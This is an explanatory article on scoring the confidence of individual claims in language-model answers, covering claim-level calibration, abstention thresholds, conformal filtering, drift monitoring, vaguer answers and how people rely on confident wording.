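Long answers often mix true and false statements, even when the model is given the source text. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that tests whether models add unsupported claims when they summarise a supplied document. The latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. A single confidence score for a whole answer doesn't show which sentence to doubt. It is also ambiguous, because it could mean the expected share of claims that are correct or the chance that all of them are. If an answer contains four independent claims that each have a 90% chance of being correct, the first figure is 90% and the second is about 66%.

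Methods such as semantic entropy, which group whole answers by meaning, are of little use here, because two paragraphs on the same subject rarely make exactly the same claims. Abbasli and colleagues instead have GPT-4o-mini split the answer into atomic claims of at most 15 words. Each claim must make sense on its own, so the program replaces pronouns with names. It then calculates:

confidence = a × agreement + (1 − a) × verification

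Agreement is the share of other sampled answers that contain the claim. Verification is a score for the claim on its own, based on either stated confidence or token probabilities. The developer uses graded answers to choose a value for *a* between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model writes: "*Inception* is a 2010 film that Christopher Nolan wrote and directed. It won the Academy Award for Best Picture." The last statement is false. With invented scores and a = 0.5:

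| Claim | Agreement | Verification | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inception* came out in 2010 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Christopher Nolan directed *Inception* | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Christopher Nolan wrote *Inception* | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| *Inception* won Best Picture | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The average confidence of 0.75 looks well calibrated as a score for the whole answer, since three of the four claims are right, but it doesn't show which one is false. With separate scores, a threshold of 0.6 would remove only the false claim, the one about Best Picture. Some methods choose this threshold to give a statistical guarantee on the remaining claims. The Brier score over the four claims is 0.05, compared with 0.19 if each claim had a score of 0.75.

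The third row shows a weakness of agreement. Half of the sampled answers don't include the claim that Nolan wrote the film, but they may not contradict it either. Agreement treats an omission like a contradiction, so it underrates true details that a model mentions only occasionally. Verification doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the verifier's knowledge.

### Mixed results for claim-level scores

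Abbasli and colleagues tested the method in a workshop paper of August 2026. They compared it with, among others, temperature scaling of a single score for the whole answer. For GPT-4o:

| Dataset | Method | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Claim-level | 0.006 | 0.208 | 0.623 |
| TriviaQA | Temperature scaling | 0.096 | 0.165 | 0.765 |
| TruthfulQA | Claim-level | 0.412 | 0.330 | 0.370 |
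| TruthfulQA | Temperature scaling | 0.118 | 0.027 | 0.408 |

On TriviaQA, the claim-level scores had a far lower ECE but a worse Brier score, and they were worse at separating right from wrong. The ECE of 0.006 is therefore weak evidence for the method. It also doesn't support combining the two signals, because the best value of a was 1, which uses agreement alone. Across five models and two datasets, the reported results combine both signals in only three of ten cases.

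On TruthfulQA, the claim-level method did worse on all three measures. The reported AURC of 0.002 is possible only if the grader marked very few answers wrong, and with accuracy that high, an ECE of 0.412 has to come mainly from scores that were too low. The two AUROC figures rest on a handful of wrong answers, so they mean very little. The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4o confidently repeats popular misconceptions, so agreement and verification both come out high for false claims. That is a real danger, but their figures suggest it doesn't explain these results.

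The method also requires many model calls. A typical answer contained about four claims, so Abbasli and colleagues estimate six calls per answer, compared with one for temperature scaling. Sampling extra answers to measure agreement would add more calls.

### Training a model to score its own claims

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) introduces CURE, which trains a model to list its claims with a confidence for each, so that no other program has to score them afterwards. CURE follows two earlier approaches, LitCab and L2RF. LitCab adds a small layer to a model to correct its token probabilities. L2RF uses reinforcement learning to reward accurate, detailed and relevant answers, but it doesn't train confidence.

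CURE works in three stages:

1. The model learns the format from examples. A checker compares each claim with search results, and a larger model rewrites the confidence to be high for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Reinforcement learning then discourages irrelevant or uncheckable claims.
2. The model learns from pairs of responses that make the same claims with different confidences. Direct preference optimisation trains it to prefer the corrected version.
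3. Reinforcement learning rewards accurate claims. Each right claim earns 0.4 and each wrong one loses 0.6, so adding a claim pays off on average only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. The reward does not apply to the text that expresses confidence.

The researchers tested CURE with Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of general questions, FactBench and LongFact, and on writing biographies:

| Test set | Accuracy, L2RF | Accuracy, CURE | AUROC, base model | AUROC, LitCab | AUROC, CURE |
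|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.541 | 0.575 | 0.667 |
| LongFact | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.591 | 0.601 | 0.669 |
| Biographies | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.691 | 0.693 | 0.676 |

CURE improved accuracy, the share of claims that the evidence supported, on all three sets. Part of the gain probably comes from leaving out doubtful claims, which the reward encourages. Liu and Wang report that CURE's answers still covered about as many of the expected facts as the base model's.

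The effect on calibration was much weaker. On FactBench, ECE fell from 0.162 for the base model to 0.136, but on biographies it rose from 0.124 to 0.189. Liu and Wang attribute the base model's good result on biographies to uniformly low confidence that happened to match its low accuracy of 45.7%. That can't be the full explanation, because the base model also ranked the biographical claims slightly better than CURE did.

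CURE's Brier scores were 0.195 on FactBench and 0.268 on biographies. Giving every claim a confidence equal to CURE's accuracy would have produced better (lower) scores of 0.132 and 0.225. The trained confidences can help identify doubtful claims, but they aren't reliable as probabilities without further correction.

Liu and Wang also tried training accuracy and confidence together, with a Brier term in the reward. About 95% of the confidences ended up above 0.9. As the model improved, most of its claims were right, so the reward nearly always favored high confidence. Responses to the same question also made different claims, so the differences in reward mostly reflected which claims were right and gave little signal about confidence.

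CURE's separate stages worked better for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.667 on FactBench compared with 0.621 for the best joint version. That joint version had a slightly better Brier score, 0.188. Stage 2, which Liu and Wang call calibration optimisation, raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.648, but ECE barely changed and the Brier score got worse.

### Linked claims, bad splits and shared misconceptions

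Claims in an answer often depend on one another. Pavlíček and colleagues give the invented example that the founder of Acme was born in France, which rests on three facts: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is in France. If each fact is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all three are right is between 70% and 90%, depending on how much their errors coincide. A system that scores each statement separately might give the conclusion 0.95 because it sounds plausible, even though the facts behind it don't justify that score. Removing a low-scoring fact can also leave later sentences unsupported.

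One response is to make the links explicit. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil (2026) splits a scientific claim into the conditions it requires and checks each against the evidence before deciding whether to support the claim, refute it or abstain. This works when the conditions are easy to list. Abbasli and colleagues leave the problem of linked claims in long answers for future work.

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. Abbasli and colleagues checked 50 examples by hand and estimate that extraction errors affect up to 8–12% of claims. Some extracted claims contained two assertions, and others made no sense outside the answer. Splitting can also drop a qualifier. If "aspirin can prevent heart attacks in some patients" becomes "aspirin prevents heart attacks", a verifier may rightly reject a claim that the answer never made.

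An answer's measured accuracy depends on how finely it is split into claims, even when every split is correct. The *Inception* answer is 75% accurate if writing and directing count as two claims, and 67% accurate if they count as one. This complicates the comparison between CURE and the other methods, because CURE lists its own claims, while a separate program extracts them from the other models' answers.

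The hardest errors to catch are those that the writer and the verifier share. A model that repeats a false belief in every sample will probably also approve it when asked to verify it. Using a different model as the verifier may help less than expected. In the experiments with 300 real-world claims, Pavlíček and colleagues had one model propose findings with quotations from the evidence and another audit them. Neither an auditor from a different model family nor a larger auditor made the approved verdicts more accurate or made their errors more independent of those of the model that judged the claims alone.

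Checking claims against outside evidence is more independent of the model that wrote them. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested two confidence scores on 958 answers. The share of an answer's claims that passed an external check had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the models' stated confidence. But a language model still has to interpret the evidence, and it can misread a passage in the same way as the model that wrote the claim. CURE's training labels share this weakness because they come from an automatic checker. If the checker wrongly accepts a common misconception, CURE learns to state it with high confidence.

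## Deciding when to answer, abstain or check

Once a system has a confidence score, it can give its answer, decline to answer, or send the question for a slower check, such as another search or a review by a human reader. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

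p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the system should answer above t and abstain below it. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. The answer "Michio Sugeno", with its P(True) score of 0.70, would lose 0.2 on average, so the system should withhold it.

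A developer can calculate t from the harm a wrong answer does. If one wrong answer does as much harm as nine right answers do good, the penalty is 9 and t is 0.9.

The rule needs calibrated scores. At t = 0.75, a system that gives a score of 0.9 to answers that are right only 60% of the time loses an average of 0.6 points per answer, although its scores imply a gain of 0.6. The rule also needs scores that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. At the same threshold, a system that scores every answer 0.6 would never answer.

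The threshold applies to each answer, not to overall accuracy. If half of a system's answers have a 95% chance of being right and half have a 60% chance, answering everything gives an accuracy of 77.5%, which would satisfy a user who wants 75% of answers to be right. The threshold rule still withholds the second half, because each of those answers loses points on average.

Checking is a third option. If a check always finds the right answer but carries a 0.3-point penalty, checking scores 0.7 points. At t = 0.75, answering directly is then better only when p is above 0.925. A check that cannot succeed, such as another search for the claim about Sugeno's violin, only adds the penalty.

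### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". This is the same as setting t to 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, guessing a stranger's birthday earns about 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns 0.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring helps to explain why models still state falsehoods confidently after all their training. They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. In their view, adding more tests for false statements won't help much as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose stating t and the penalty in the instructions for each question, so that a model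 knows when a guess is worthwhile. (They list a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their own formula gives 3.)

The arithmetic is clearly right. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that developers' pursuit of benchmark scores causes the overconfidence, but they don't test this in an experiment.

A later version of their proposal gives t points for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering then earns p on average and abstaining earns t, so the rule is still to answer only when p exceeds t, but no score is negative. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models this way. The models abstained more as t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored lower than a model that always abstains.

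### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Moon tested twelve versions of four small open models on TriviaQA and PopQA. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. The wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the threshold did, so a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is following the threshold.

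The models could have failed because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. Moon checked this by giving them the probability that their answer was correct, and they still barely responded to the threshold.

GPT-4o, a larger model, did make some use of its confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), its confidence on multiple-choice questions predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as other factors, such as question difficulty. But Moon cites a finding that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%. A model can evidently abstain when it is less confident and still use the wrong cutoff.

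Developers can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had the models answer every question, corrected their P(True) scores with isotonic regression, and kept only the answers that scored above t:

| t | Answered, "I abstain" prompt | Accuracy | Answered, external threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

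At t = 0.5, the external threshold scored 0.092 points per question above a model that always abstains, compared with 0.025 for the prompt. At t = 0.75, the difference between the two was too small to tell which was better. A perfect selector would have gained 0.237 and 0.119 points at these thresholds, so both methods missed most of the possible benefit. The correction also needed enough graded answers. For one model at t = 0.75, it did worse than always abstaining when fitted on 100 answers but better when fitted on 200.

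Training can make a model respond to the threshold t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt failed. A common training method subtracts the average reward of a group of responses from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group with two right answers and two wrong ones, the rewards are 1 and −1 at t = 0.5, and 1 and −9 at t = 0.9. The method turns both pairs into 1 and −1, so the model cannot learn that mistakes are penalized more heavily at the higher threshold.

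He and colleagues left out the division and gradually scaled down the largest penalties to keep training stable. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to adjust to the target, but at 0.9 its accuracy was still well below it.

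### Choosing a cutoff with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods use graded examples to choose a score cutoff that limits how often errors get through. The score doesn't have to be calibrated. The guarantee holds even if the score is bad at separating true claims from false ones, but the filter then has to delete many more claims.

Suppose a developer has 99 long answers, each split into claims with a score and a grade, and wants at most 10% of filtered answers to contain a false claim. The steps are:

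1. For each answer, find the highest score that any false claim received, or 0 if every claim is true. Any cutoff at or above this value removes all of that answer's false claims.
2. Sort the 99 values from lowest to highest.
3. Take the value at position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90 as the cutoff.
4. In new answers, keep only the claims that score above the cutoff.

If a new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its value is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs. In 90 of those positions, the value is no higher than the cutoff, so the filter removes every false claim from that answer.

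If the 90th value is 0.80, the earlier answer about *Inception* keeps the claims that scored 0.94 and 0.99. It loses the false claim about Best Picture, which scored 0.35, but also the true claim that Christopher Nolan wrote the film, which scored 0.72.

The 90% is an average over many calibration sets and many new answers. It assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the new ones could just as well have been among the 99. It does not mean that this particular answer has a 90% chance of being free of errors, or that answers about one subject do. It doesn't apply to a different mix of questions. Even with the same mix, an unlucky set of 99 can give a poor cutoff. For 95% of calibration sets, the long-run success rate will be between about 83% and 95%.

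An empty answer also counts as a success, because it contains no false claims.

### How much the filters remove

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested such a filter on systems that search up to three times, using earlier results to write the next query. The test used two models and 60 questions from each of three datasets. Before filtering, the retrieved evidence supported every claim in 56% to 76% of answers. Filtering raised this to 89% to 91% with a 90% target, and to 96% to 97% with a 95% target.

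The filters met or nearly met their targets, but mostly by deleting text:

| Model and dataset | Target | Answers not empty | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 90% | 32.0% | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 95% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 90% | 78.0% | 60.3% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 95% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |
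| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 90% | 60.6% | 32.4% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 95% | 22.0% | 8.4% | 90.8% |

On Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, the stricter target did not make the remaining answers more reliable. Users would have seen an answer to about one question in ten, and more than a quarter of those answers contained an unsupported claim. The cause may be the score, which measures how closely a claim resembles a retrieved passage. A sentence that names the wrong winner can resemble the passage almost as closely as one that names the right winner.

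The small samples also made the filter harsher. Each cutoff came from 30 calibration answers. For a 95% target, the formula gives 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to the 30th value, so the worst of the 30 answers determined how much the filter deleted from all the others.

A single cutoff can also be too lenient for some subjects and too strict for others. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) asked models to write about eight kinds of subject. They aimed for all the claims that passed the cutoff to be right in 80% of answers. With a single cutoff for Gemma 3 12B, the result was 65% for artworks and 88% for films.

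The adaptive method trains a small network to predict from the prompt how strict the cutoff needs to be. It uses that prediction to rescale the scores, then applies the usual conformal step to a separate set of graded answers. The rates became 81% for artworks and 80% for films. Across all eight subjects, the average distance from the target fell from 6.5 points to 0.9. The formal guarantee holds only on average over all prompts, so the improvement within subjects is an experimental result.

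Adapting the cutoff saved little content. With Mistral 7B, the ordinary filter removed 82.2% of the correct claims and the adaptive one removed 82.0%, even though the target allowed one answer in five to contain a mistake.

### New topics, later dates and other languages

Kamath, Jia and Liang posed the problem of deciding which questions a system should answer when some come from outside its training data (*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, 2020).

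Moon's experiments show how a threshold can fail on a new topic. When Moon fitted the P(True) correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects, the system answered 29% of the questions at t = 0.75 and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining, so fewer than 75% of its answers must have been right. A correction fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA made the system too cautious, but at t = 0.5 it still clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt. If developers don't know which questions users will ask, fitting on harder ones is safer, although the system will then withhold some good answers.

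Questions whose answers change over time cause a different problem. A model trained before an election may still name the previous office-holder with high confidence, and sampling it again would produce the same name. Answer keys also go out of date, so a developer who tests only on an old question set could miss the problem.

Changing the language can affect both calibration and discrimination. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, compared eight model families on multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. Four of them show the range:

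| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 0.804 | 0.641 |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | 0.738 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 0.823 | 0.734 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 0.647 | 0.564 |

LLaMA3 tended to be underconfident outside English, so a threshold chosen on English questions would withhold too many right answers in other languages. Aya was overconfident in every language. Fitting a separate correction for each language could fix the level of the confidence scores, but it would not make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, which measures that separation, was lower outside English for all eight families.

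Zhou and colleagues found that, in other languages, probabilities read from some of the model's later layers were often better calibrated than those from the last layer. Only developers who can run the model themselves can use this method.

### Detecting drift and refitting

A developer can track the spread of the confidence scores and the share of questions above the threshold without grading any answers. A sudden shift in either suggests that the questions have changed. But a model that is confidently wrong about a new subject may produce the same high scores as before, so the developer also needs to grade a random sample of answers at regular intervals.

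If the scores are calibrated, the expected number of right answers in that sample is the sum of the scores, and the variance of that number is the sum of f × (1 − f), where f is each answer's score. For 200 answers that each score 0.9, the developer should expect 180 right answers, with a standard deviation of about 4.2. Any count from 172 to 188 is unremarkable, but 168 would be a warning sign.

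A weekly check with these limits would raise a false alarm about once every 20 weeks, so it makes sense to grade a second sample before changing anything. The check can also miss small changes. If accuracy fell from 90% to 87%, the expected count would be 174, which is still within the normal range. The sample should include questions the system declined, so that the developer can tell if it has become too cautious. Opposite changes in two subjects or languages can cancel out, so the main subjects and languages need their own checks.

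The developer needs to refit the calibration whenever the model, prompt or retriever changes, even without an alarm. After an alarm, a new Platt curve may be enough if the right answers still rank above the wrong ones. If AUROC has dropped, the developer will have to send more questions for checking or find a better score. A conformal filter needs a new calibration set drawn from current questions, because the old and new answers are no longer exchangeable.

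### Giving a less specific answer

A system that is unsure of an exact date may be almost certain of the decade. At t = 0.75, an exact year with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.2 points on average. If the decade has a 95% chance of being right and is worth half a point to the user, it earns an average of 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.325 points. The vaguer answer is better than either giving the exact year or abstaining.

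*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applied this idea to long answers. The method splits an answer into claims and prompts the model for its confidence in each. For every doubtful claim, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and scores those too. The system keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, deletes the claim if none does, and rewrites the remaining claims as ordinary text.

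To compare this with simply deleting claims, they had to measure how much information a vague claim keeps. They did so by counting how many people or things in the database Wikidata fit it:

information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of that type)

The database contains about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore counts as 0.39 and "born in England" as 0.28.

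The researchers plotted a risk-coverage curve, which shows the share of remaining claims that their fact-checker could not support at each level of retained information. Making claims vaguer instead of deleting them reduced the area under this curve by 21% on biographies and 13% on general questions, averaged over five models. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. Telling the model from the start to match its level of detail to its uncertainty worked less well. At the same level of information, its error rates were about 12 points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on general questions.

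These results are a good reason to use vaguer claims in long texts. Human and model judges also generally preferred the edited answers to the originals, though the size of the preference varied between models. The benefit is less clear for short questions. Someone who asks who won the Rosenblatt award in 2010 learns almost nothing from "a researcher", although the formula would still give that answer some credit. The method also relies on the model's stated confidence, so it leaves a false claim unchanged if that confidence is high.

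### How people respond to confident wording

Users often see a phrase such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's" instead of a confidence score. In the 2022 user study by Si and colleagues, people sometimes overruled good scores, and these phrases leave even more room for interpretation.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had models answer exam questions with a phrase that expressed certainty or doubt. GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of the English answers it expressed with certainty, and in about 15% of those in French, German and Japanese. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong in 38% of such answers in English and 77% in German.

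They then recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three language pairs and showed them hard geography questions with only the opening words of a model's reply. Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They never saw the answer itself, so they had to decide mainly by the wording.

| Language | Relied on strong wording | Over-reliance risk, GPT-4o | Over-reliance risk, Llama-3.1-8B |
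|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 7.5% | 25.2% |
| French | 54.5% | 8.7% | 34.2% |
| German | 61.9% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 11.7% | 55.0% |

The over-reliance risk is the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong, multiplied by the share of such answers that people relied on. The two shares come from different sets of questions, and multiplying them assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. The risk also covers only strongly worded answers. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases expressed doubt, but participants were more willing to rely on doubtful wording in Japanese than in English, which reduced the protection that the extra hedging gave them.

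Leaving out such phrases doesn't make people more careful either. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain statements, such as "The answer is…", even more than on strongly worded ones. A developer who hides a low score and shows only the answer may therefore encourage more trust than the score justifies. Translating English phrases for doubt is risky, because speakers of another language may take them less seriously. It is better to test each phrase with the people who will read it, and to use it only for scores that justify how much they rely on it.
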